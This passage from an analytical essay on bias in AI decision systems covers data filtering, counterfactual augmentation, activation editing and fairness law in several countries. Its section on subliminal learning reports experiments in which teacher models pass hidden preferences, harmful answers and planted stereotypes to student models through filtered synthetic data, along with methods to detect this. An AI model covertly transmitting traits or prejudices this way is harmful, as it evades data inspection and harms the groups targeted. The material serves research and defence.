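Amsterdam could weight its training cases because each one had a label and the city knew the applicant's nationality. The text used to pretrain a language model has neither, and there is far more of it. Pythia 1B is small by current standards, but its 143,000 training steps covered about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), based on Yahia and colleagues' figure of about 21 billion for the first 10,000 steps.

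On paper, reweighing has an equivalent for text. To measure how strongly two words go together, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

The fraction is the reciprocal of Kamiran and Calders's weight. Suppose 1% of passages mention Italians, 0.5% contain "lazy", and 0.01% contain both. If the words were independent, only 0.005% would contain both, so halving the weight of the passages that contain both would roughly remove the association. But this also disturbs the balance of the many other words in those passages. A passage denying that Italians are lazy also gets the same weight as one claiming it.

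Controlling the data also requires finding the groups in it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied whose mentions filters remove. They searched 102,727 web documents with word lists and a name-recognition program, then looked up the named people's gender and country of birth. Because most text is about other things, they found only 9,975 usable sentences that mentioned a region of the world. Such a search also misses dialect, because it finds text about a group rather than text by its members.

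### Filtering and balancing the text

Developers already filter pretraining text for quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one common method, in which a small model trained on Wikipedia rates how surprising each document is and developers drop the most surprising ones. The paper notes that such a filter keeps whatever resembles its reference text. African American English doesn't much resemble Wikipedia. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 collections of pretraining text and found that the dialect made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English, which reduces the dialect's share further.

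Filters against offensive text can have a similar effect. Stranisci and colleagues compared four of them on sentences that at least one had flagged. A list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged ones, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

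A developer could instead choose sources to reduce prejudice. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different selections of text, with everything else held fixed. They scored each model by how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so 50% is neutral. Removing Reddit brought the gender score closer to neutral on both tests, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality rating raised the overall score by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another. Models trained on two collections separately scored 61.0% and 61.9%, while a model trained on a mixture of both scored 63.5%.

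Some of this is probably chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same text with different random seeds. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on one test and 0.8 on the other, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. If the 25 models vary as much from run to run, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the first test, so a change of 1.85 could easily be chance. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pretraining. They have good evidence that later training changes little, but they didn't find a selection of text that reliably helps.

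Adding training text may work better than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding and removing text about how AI systems behave. Once the training data included synthetic positive examples, filtering out other discussion of AI added little, and most of the benefit from filtering disappeared after post-training. Text about social groups may not work the same way, but the result is a reason to try adding examples before removing text.

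### Swapping the group cue

The usual way to add examples is to copy each sentence, change the word that signals a person's group, and train on both versions. Suppose 90 sentences in a training set call a nurse "she" and 10 call a nurse "he". Adding a swapped copy of each sentence gives 100 with each pronoun. This achieves the independence that reweighing aims for and requires no labeling.

Controlling the training data can work well on a narrow task. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a text classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between men and women. Adding a pronoun-swapped copy of every sentence cut the gap to 0.7 points but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Having a language model rewrite the sentences cut the gap only to 1.9 points, though the paper presents rewriting as the better method because the examples are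 more varied.

Swapping pronouns is easier than swapping descriptive words. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) has a language model pick the replacement word from a list. For "the young researcher", the candidates include "wrinkly" and "geezer", and the recommended choice is "senior". That reads naturally, but a senior researcher is one of high rank, so the swap changes more than age. Some facts can't be swapped at all. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit that changed the sex and name of emergency patients, left out pregnancies and prostate complaints, and anyone making training data this way would have to do the same.

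Dialect is harder still, because it involves grammar as well as vocabulary. Someone has to write each matched version.

### Fine-tuning on equal answers

Kondapally and colleagues used such pairs, the tweets and translations with which they had measured bias, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on chosen examples. The model first rated each standard English tweet on the same traits as before. The researchers then trained it to give that rating to both versions of the tweet. They chose the standard English ratings as the target because those were less negative. They kept a tenth of the pairs, about 200, out of training for the final test.

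When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialects narrowed for half of the 12 traits. The paper's three lists of the traits that improved contradict one another. In its detailed results, the gap narrowed for traits including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, and widened for intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness.

When the model rated the two versions side by side, the gap narrowed for only four traits and widened for eight, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, though most changes were small. The training had used only separate ratings, so the model had learned to give matching answers to that form of question. It had no examples of direct comparison, where a slight remaining preference is enough to push the two ratings apart. This explanation fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training largely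 preserves the internal patterns behind stereotypes. The obvious next step is to add side-by-side ratings to the training data.

Telling the model to be fair reduced the side-by-side gap and sometimes did better than fine-tuning. But the results depended on the wording of the instruction and varied between runs, which is a serious drawback in a system that has to treat defendants consistently.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one targeted bias can worsen others that were not targeted. A builder who fine-tunes on dialect pairs should therefore also repeat the tests for sex, religion and disability.

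### Correcting too far

Training can also overshoot its goal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to answer survey questions as particular kinds of people, then compared the answers with those of real respondents. All 18 leaned towards the socially approved answer, and 17 were more averse to harm than people are. The average shift was small. Across all categories, the models' answers fell on the kinder side 52.7% of the time, where 50% would match people.

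Post-training seems to cause the shift, which was larger after instruction training than before it at four of the five Qwen2.5 sizes tested. The models had also lost part of the human range. When the researchers told three of them to play selfish or callous people, the models' answers on harm and social approval still didn't fall below the human average.

Li and colleagues' remedy can itself go too far. They ask each question twice, once with a description of the person and once without, and divide the first set of probabilities by a power of the second:

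P*(answer) ∝ P(answer | person) / P(answer | no person)^α

Suppose a model gives the kind answer a probability of 70% with the description and 60% without it. The corrected probability is 66% with α = 0.5 and 61% with α = 1. If 66% of real people give the kind answer, α = 1 corrects too far. In tests on one model, α = 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human level, while α = 1 pushed several below it.

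The study measured survey answers, not decisions about people, so it doesn't prove that post-training caused the preference for Black and female applicants that several hiring tests have found. Karvonen and Marks tested another possible cause, the language about diversity in the company description they gave the models, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. Overcorrection in training is a plausible explanation that nobody has confirmed. Whatever the cause, a builder who trains a model against prejudice should test it at several strengths of correction and record which group is ahead each time.

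### Traits that pass through clean data

Reading the training data and removing whatever looks prejudiced can fail when another model wrote the data, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026. Using models to write training examples is now common. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had this "teacher" produce only numbers. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on those numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

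The same thing happened with computer code. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect, called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how training data made up only of numbers can carry a preference. Suppose a teacher model normally writes odd numbers 50% of the time, and 52% of the time when told to love owls. The owl instruction then raises the log-probability of an odd number by ln(0.52/0.50) = 0.039 and lowers that of an even number by 0.041. The average over the owl teacher's output is 0.52 × 0.039 − 0.48 × 0.041, or about 0.0008 per number, which is too small for a reader to notice. Over 10,000 numbers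 it adds up to 8, which makes the whole dataset about e^8, or 3,000, times as probable with the instruction as without it. Training moves a student model towards giving the data a higher probability, and if the student is a copy of the teacher, this also moves it towards a preference for owls.

The link between a preference for owls and the numbers a model writes is probably an accident of that particular network. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's internal numbers and used the same noisy version as teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the effect if the preference passed through meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. An accidental link would also explain why the student usually has to share the teacher's base model.

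The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's internal numbers instead of using LoRA, which adds a small set of new numbers and takes less computation. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% before training. These results come from open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method, so the finding may not apply there.

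Racial and religious prejudice has passed from one model to another through filtered data in at least one experiment. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a stereotype, such as that Muslims are dangerous or that poor people are lazy. The teachers wrote stories and code, and the researchers discarded anything that mentioned the group even indirectly. They trained student models on the rest, then tested them with questions that didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct reply was "unknown". The researchers scored prejudice by multiplying a model's lean towards the stereotype by its error rate, with a maximum score of 100. After training on the stories, the score rose by 27 to 46 points for the stereotype about Muslims and by 9 to 17 for one about Black people. These figures use each student's highest score over several rounds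 of training, so they overstate the typical effect. The result on race is also hard to interpret, because the stereotype was about athletic ability but the paper's sample question is about who probably committed a crime.

Code had a weaker effect than stories, and solutions to mathematics problems had almost none. Data from a different family of models usually had a weaker effect too, and in one case slightly reduced the bias. When the teacher was an ordinary model, training on its output lowered the score or barely changed it. The experiment therefore shows that someone could plant a prejudice this way. It is still an inference that an ordinary model's own prejudices pass unnoticed into a model for hiring or sentencing, and these results are slight evidence against it.

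Builders can do more than inspect a dataset's content. Cho and colleagues measured how much more probable a dataset became when they put a prejudiced statement in front of it, compared with 20 neutral statements of the same form. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones. It caught five of the six datasets with the racial stereotype but only one of the six with the stereotype about men and leadership. Liu and colleagues penalised the student model during training for drifting towards the trait, which cut harmful answers from 29.6% to 6.5%. Both methods require the builder to know which trait to look for.

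Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, remove that requirement. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change that all the resulting models share. Suppose three datasets move a model by 2, 6 and 10 units towards better coding, and by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 units towards liking owls. The average is larger for coding, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.56 for coding and 37.5 for owls, so the more consistent change stands out. The builder can then exaggerate that change to identify it, and remove it. So far the method has worked for animal preferences. It assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, which is doubtful if the tasks consist of judging people.

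Knowing where the data came from may be the most reliable safeguard. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher model's preference passed to a student model trained on the teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text, even when that text contradicted the preference. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points with unrelated text and 18 with contradictory text. The paper suggests recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly. A builder who commissions synthetic case files can do this, but nobody can reconstruct the full history of pretraining text collected from the web.

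### Predicting the effect before training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how new data will change a model, since training the model to find out is expensive. They run the model on the data before training it and average its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They then add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. If the answers shift towards some preference, training on the data should shift them the same way.

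They tested this on datasets with hidden preferences. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named the favourite.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth is wrong. Training on ordinary data also almost eliminated New York from the answers, so something other than the hidden preference caused the fall. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to read the data detected nothing in any of the four cases.

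The method took about a fifth of the computing time of training. But the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, and a builder who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which multiple will work best. Every example in these datasets came from a biased teacher, whereas a real dataset would mix biased and ordinary examples. The researchers also didn't test the method on prejudice against a group. For now, a builder could use it to decide which datasets to examine first, but not to conclude that a dataset is safe.

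### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks left the training data alone and changed the model's activations while it was making decisions. They first ran the model on invented cases that differed in race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, that represents race or sex inside the model. They then adjusted every activation v:

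v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the groups. If cases about Black applicants average 4 and those about white applicants average 2, b is 3. The activations for an applicant at 3.8 and another at 2.1 both move to 3 along that direction and are otherwise unchanged.

In tests with realistic details about the employer, instructions not to discriminate had left gaps of up to 12 percentage points. The edit reduced these gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as historically Black Morehouse College's, although the researchers had found the direction using different cues. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others.

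On this evidence, editing activations works better than any of the data controls for language models. It still worked when the setting changed, unlike Kondapally and colleagues' fine-tuning, and it needs no new training. But Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, and they didn't test dialect or side-by-side ranking. Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals, which a court renting a commercial model wouldn't have.

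The signal may also survive in another form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried three simpler edits for switching gender inside Llama 2 7B. After the edits, a newly trained detector could recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, up from 78% before any edit. Those edits aimed to replace one gender with the other, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved both to the middle at every layer, so their edit may leave less of the signal behind. A recoverable signal also doesn't have to influence the decision. Still, the builder should judge the edit by the decisions the model makes afterwards, rather than assume that it erased the signal.

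Even a perfect edit would only make the model treat matching files alike. It wouldn't correct arrest records that uneven policing has distorted. Cue-swapped examples have the same limitation, because each copy keeps the original's record. Correcting the distortion takes better records or a different prediction target, as it does for a risk score.

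## What the law requires and permits

Courts in Canada and England have held that a public body can break the law by failing to check a decision model for bias, even if nobody proves the model is biased. Correcting a bias carries a different legal risk, especially in the United States, because most corrections use the protected attribute.

### The duty to look for bias

In *Ewert v. Canada* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The scores affected his security level, his requests for temporary leave and the service's recommendations on parole. The service had known since 2000 that the tools might not be valid for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research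 to find out.

A Canadian statute requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that this duty covers risk scores and that the service had breached it. Ewert had to prove only that the service hadn't taken reasonable steps to check the scores, not that they were wrong. The other two judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping. The majority seems right, because on the other reading a worthless score would satisfy the law as long as the service recorded it correctly.

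The Supreme Court of Canada told the service to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools. Depending on the results, the service might have to modify them or stop using them on Indigenous prisoners. But Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including the one for unequal treatment, because he couldn't show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. His own expert said that some cultural bias was likely but could range from tolerable to profound. The service was best placed to measure that bias, so its failure to do the research helped it defend against these claims. The ruling also left every past decision about Ewert in place.

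In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had used it at about 50 public events and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces for matches with a watchlist. British public authorities have an equality duty to consider whether their policies might discriminate. A lower court found no breach because nothing suggested that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking information about possible bias.

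The police argued that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, and that a human check doesn't show whether the software is biased. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but held that the police couldn't hand their own duty over to a supplier. The fact that the project was a trial didn't help the police either, because a trial is when an authority most needs to find out whether its software is biased.

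The police also offered statistics from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no sign of bias. The Court of Appeal objected that he didn't know how many people of each race or sex had walked past the cameras, because the software deleted the faces that didn't match. He could therefore calculate a false discovery rate but not a false positive rate.

The rate he could calculate was also less reassuring than he thought. False alerts made up 82% of the alerts about women and 66% of those about men. The 95% confidence interval for this gap of 16 percentage points is about 6 to 26. That interval is too narrow, because many of the false alerts about women involved the same two watchlist faces, but the figures hardly support a finding of no bias. Only about five alerts concerned people he didn't class as white, which is too few to show anything about race.

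Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcome the judgment as guidance on whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm. According to a British government blog post, *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), the judgment is likely to matter for public algorithms generally. But both rulings rest on statutes that bind public bodies, and neither specifies a sample size, a measure of unfairness or a largest acceptable gap.

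### Europe's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act also binds private developers. Article 10 covers the data used to train and test any system that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine this data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act puts particular emphasis on cases where a model's outputs affect its later inputs, as in predictive policing.

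Developers also have to state what they assume the data measure. For a risk score, this should make clear the difference between re-arrest and reoffending. The data must be representative enough for the purpose and suit the setting where the system will be used. Amsterdam trained a model for all welfare applicants on past investigations, which would be hard to defend under this rule. But Article 10 doesn't prescribe a measure of unfairness, so the city could still have chosen its own measure.

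The Act's third annex lists the high-risk uses, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it in *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*. The European Commission gives examples on two guidance pages, *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's risk of reoffending for police, probation officers, prisons or criminal courts | Yes |
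| Drafting a judgment, or suggesting how the law applies to the facts of a case | Yes |
| Ranking emergency calls for police dispatch | Yes |
| Collecting and sorting earlier convictions for a case file | No, because it only prepares the assessment |
| Transcribing hearings, or assigning cases to judges by workload | No |
| Predicting where burglaries will happen, without identifying anyone | No |

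A language model that proposes a criminal sentence would therefore be high-risk. The Act bans some predictions outright, such as predicting solely from a profile of someone's personal characteristics that they will commit a crime. Scores for defendants and prisoners can fall outside the ban because they also use verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a conviction.

The last row of the table shows a serious gap. The algorithm that Lum and Isaac ran on Oakland's records predicted where crime would happen rather than who would commit it, and it would still have sent police disproportionately to Black residents. Under the Commission's reading, the developer of such a system wouldn't have to follow Article 10.

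None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court could therefore keep using an existing risk score for more than three years without meeting Article 10, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

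### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

An auditor can't compare error rates by race without knowing people's race. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation without a specific legal ground. The AI Act already gave developers of high-risk systems such a ground for finding and correcting bias. The 2026 regulation moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, so developers can start testing before the high-risk duties apply.

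The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised staff can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
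4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

The first condition matters most for language models. A paired test uses invented cases, so an auditor running one would struggle to justify collecting real people's religion or ethnicity. An auditor measuring error rates has a stronger case, because synthetic records can't show how often a model wrongly flags real people.

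The fourth and fifth conditions could hinder good testing. Under the fourth, outside auditors may be unable to see the records. Lighthouse Reports had to work from totals in Amsterdam for a similar reason. Under the fifth, a developer who deletes the data after correcting a bias can't use it to check whether the correction lasted, and Amsterdam's correction did not last. The sensible reading is that a developer hasn't corrected a bias until the model has passed a test in use, but the regulation doesn't state this explicitly.

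Sex, age and nationality aren't in the specially protected class of data, so Amsterdam could have reweighted by nationality without relying on Article 4a. The article also doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

Article 4a permits an organisation to process the data but does not authorise it to treat people unequally. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference. A court could object to separate cut-offs for ethnic groups on similar grounds. Deleting the data would also be harder with separate cut-offs than with reweighing, because separate cut-offs require each person's group at every decision.

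### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Black applicants met those requirements less often, and the Supreme Court held that the company had broken federal employment law even without intending to discriminate.

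The Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination by government, as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Disparate-impact claims therefore depend on statutes and regulations, and the main federal statutes cover employment and housing. A defendant cannot prove a constitutional violation just by showing that a bail model wrongly flags Black people twice as often as other people.

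Complying with one of these rules can make it harder to comply with the other. Leaving race out of a model's inputs is a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but it does little about disparate impact because other inputs can act as proxies for race. Using race to reduce the impact may itself be disparate treatment. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in 2009 that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but the Court still hasn't done so.

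### Whether a correction is itself discrimination

Scalia was writing about *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven gave 118 firefighters a promotion exam, and no Black candidate scored high enough to be promoted immediately. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer can't discard results because of race unless it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

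In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues read this as a warning against changing an algorithm after seeing its racial results, and advised builders to design for fairness from the start. The law professor Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* protects people who relied on a particular test, and doesn't stop an employer from improving the next one. Kim has the better reading, because the firefighters had studied for months under announced rules, and the Court expressly allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to all races. Retraining a bail model before anyone uses it takes nothing away from a particular defendant.

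The 2023 ruling against Harvard is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held that the university's use of race in admissions was unlawful, partly because places are limited, so favoring some applicants disadvantages others. It also held that race may not serve as a stereotype. Government use of race has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. Outside higher education, the Court named only two interests that its past cases had accepted: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

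How these rulings apply to a model depends on where the builder uses race. Suppose a court detains people in group A who score above 62% and people in group B who score above 41%. Two people who score 50%, one from each group, are then treated differently solely because of their group, and it is hard to call that anything but disparate treatment. In hiring, a statute has barred employers since 1991 from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, religion, sex or national origin.

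Reweighing can work differently. In the opening example of two neighbourhoods, the model gave residents of A's neighbourhood a risk of 9.5% and residents of B's 5.5%. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, both figures become 7.5%. The finished model doesn't use group as an input, so a member of B who lives in A's neighbourhood gets the same reduction as a neighbour from A. But the builder chose the weights by race, to change the racial result. Residents of B's neighbourhood now get higher risk scores, whichever group they belong to.

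Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many such methods aren't disparate treatment, because a builder who takes account of race to remove an unfair feature of a model is avoiding discrimination, not giving anyone a preference. Jason Bent, another law professor, accepts in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that building race into a fairness method may count as treatment based on race. He argues that the law on affirmative action leaves some room for such methods, under both employment law and the Constitution. The Harvard ruling later narrowed the constitutional room considerably.

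Kim's argument is stronger when there is good evidence that the labels are wrong, because nobody is entitled to benefit from an error in the records. If the labels are right, equalising the groups looks much more like a preference. A government agency would be safest if a court had already found unlawful policing in that city and the weights corrected only the resulting error. General evidence that American arrest records are biased probably wouldn't be enough, because the Supreme Court requires evidence of specific discrimination, not just of discrimination in society.

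In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman also argues that the law sometimes permits a model to use race in weighing other facts. Suppose frequent changes of address predict missed court dates among white defendants but not among Black ones. A model that used race could ignore address changes when scoring Black defendants, and it would be more accurate for both groups.

Using race to improve accuracy can favour either group. Adding race to PATTERN would lower Black men's scores on the general scale but raise them on the violence scale. Few people who support the first correction would accept the second. A court that allowed race to be used for accuracy would need a principle for distinguishing the two corrections, and the Harvard ruling's objection to stereotypes applies to both.

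The rules on sex are looser. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and Wisconsin's highest court accepted COMPAS's use of sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it made the score more accurate. But statistics alone may not justify treating men and women differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer. It cited figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, but only 0.18% of young women. The Supreme Court struck the law down because a 2% arrest rate did not justify restricting all young men.

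The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the use of any of these methods on a model, so the last column below is an interpretation of the cases.

| Method | Builder uses race in training or selection | Model needs each person's race | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for a gap | No | No | Low |
| Choosing a more accurate target | No | No | Low |
| Choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models | Yes | No | Moderate |
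| Reweighing, with race left out of the inputs | Yes | No | Moderate, and higher if the labels are accurate |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes | High, and explicitly illegal for employment tests |

This is nearly the reverse of Cruz and Hardt's technical ranking, in which separate cut-offs came first.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact case about hiring has three steps. The applicant shows that a selection method rejects one group disproportionately. The employer must then show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another method, known as a less discriminatory alternative, would have served the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refused to adopt it.

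Models make such alternatives much easier to find. A builder can train hundreds of versions with different features, settings or random seeds, and many will be about equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. Black, Kim and colleagues therefore argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies covered by disparate-impact law should have a duty to make a reasonable search for these alternatives before they use a model. This is a good proposal, since the company has the data and can search easily, while a rejected applicant usually can't. The best alternative may be to predict a different target, as it was for the hospital risk score.

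The search has a statistical cost, because the model with the smallest measured gap has probably been lucky. Suppose a builder trains 100 models, and every one has a true gap in false positive rates of 8 percentage points. The builder tests them on 500 harmless people from each group, which gives each measured gap a standard error of about 2.7 points. The smallest of the 100 measured gaps will on average be about

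true gap − 2.5 × standard error × √(1 − r)

Here 2.5 is the typical distance, in standard errors, between the most extreme of 100 independent results and the average, and r is the correlation between the models' errors. This correlation is high because the builder tests all the models on the same people. With r = 0.75, the winning model appears to have a gap of 8 − 2.5 × 2.7 × 0.5 = 4.6 points. The builder would report that the search had cut the gap by over 40%, even though the true gap had not changed.

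The remedy is to test the winning model again on people whose cases were not used in the search, but this leaves fewer cases for training. If Amsterdam's 3,400 past investigations were split so that a quarter went to the search and another quarter to the final test, 1,700 would remain for training. Errors due to the small sample would grow, most of all for the groups with the fewest cases.

The same problem affects lawsuits, because an applicant's expert can nearly always find a model that would have done better on last year's data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) concludes that a legal definition of a less discriminatory alternative can't rest on numbers alone and has to take into account what search was reasonable. A court could apply this by requiring both sides to test their models on data that neither has seen.

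Whether a builder may choose a model because of its racial results is also open to dispute. The model treats identical applicants identically, which helps the builder's case. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, even though the school board had hoped the policy would make the school more diverse, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This outcome is encouraging for builders, but the Supreme Court's refusal sets no precedent.

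### What American governments enforce

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give such cases low priority, on the theory that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles hiring complaints, then set out to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025.

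An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older applicants to pursue an age-discrimination claim together against Workday, whose software screens job applications. Their claim relies on disparate impact.

Most courts and police departments receive federal money, and Justice Department regulations used to forbid recipients to adopt practices with a disparate racial impact. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling barred private individuals from suing under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the government. The department repealed the regulations in December 2025. A defendant who objects to a risk score's racial impact therefore has very little federal law to rely on.

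Some states and cities have their own rules, mostly for employers. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool and to publish the results. The audit compares selection rates by race and sex, but the city sets no pass mark. California's employment regulations have covered automated decisions since October 2025, and under them an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. New Jersey adopted general disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

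A federal executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which hadn't yet taken effect, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false results. That objection holds only if the uncorrected results are true, and they may not be when a model is trained on arrests.

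Few state rules deal with risk scores in criminal cases, but California has two. Its Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge racial disparities. A separate statute requires the agencies that run counties' pretrial risk tools to check them at least every three years for accuracy and for bias by sex, race or ethnicity.

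## What these methods leave unsettled in court

A sentencing model could still sentence people unfairly even if it treated matched cases alike, had equal error rates for every group, kept both properties in a pilot and complied with the law. Those tests compare groups and can't establish how long a sentence should be, which facts should affect it, or what a judge will do with the model's output.

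### Past sentences as the standard of correctness

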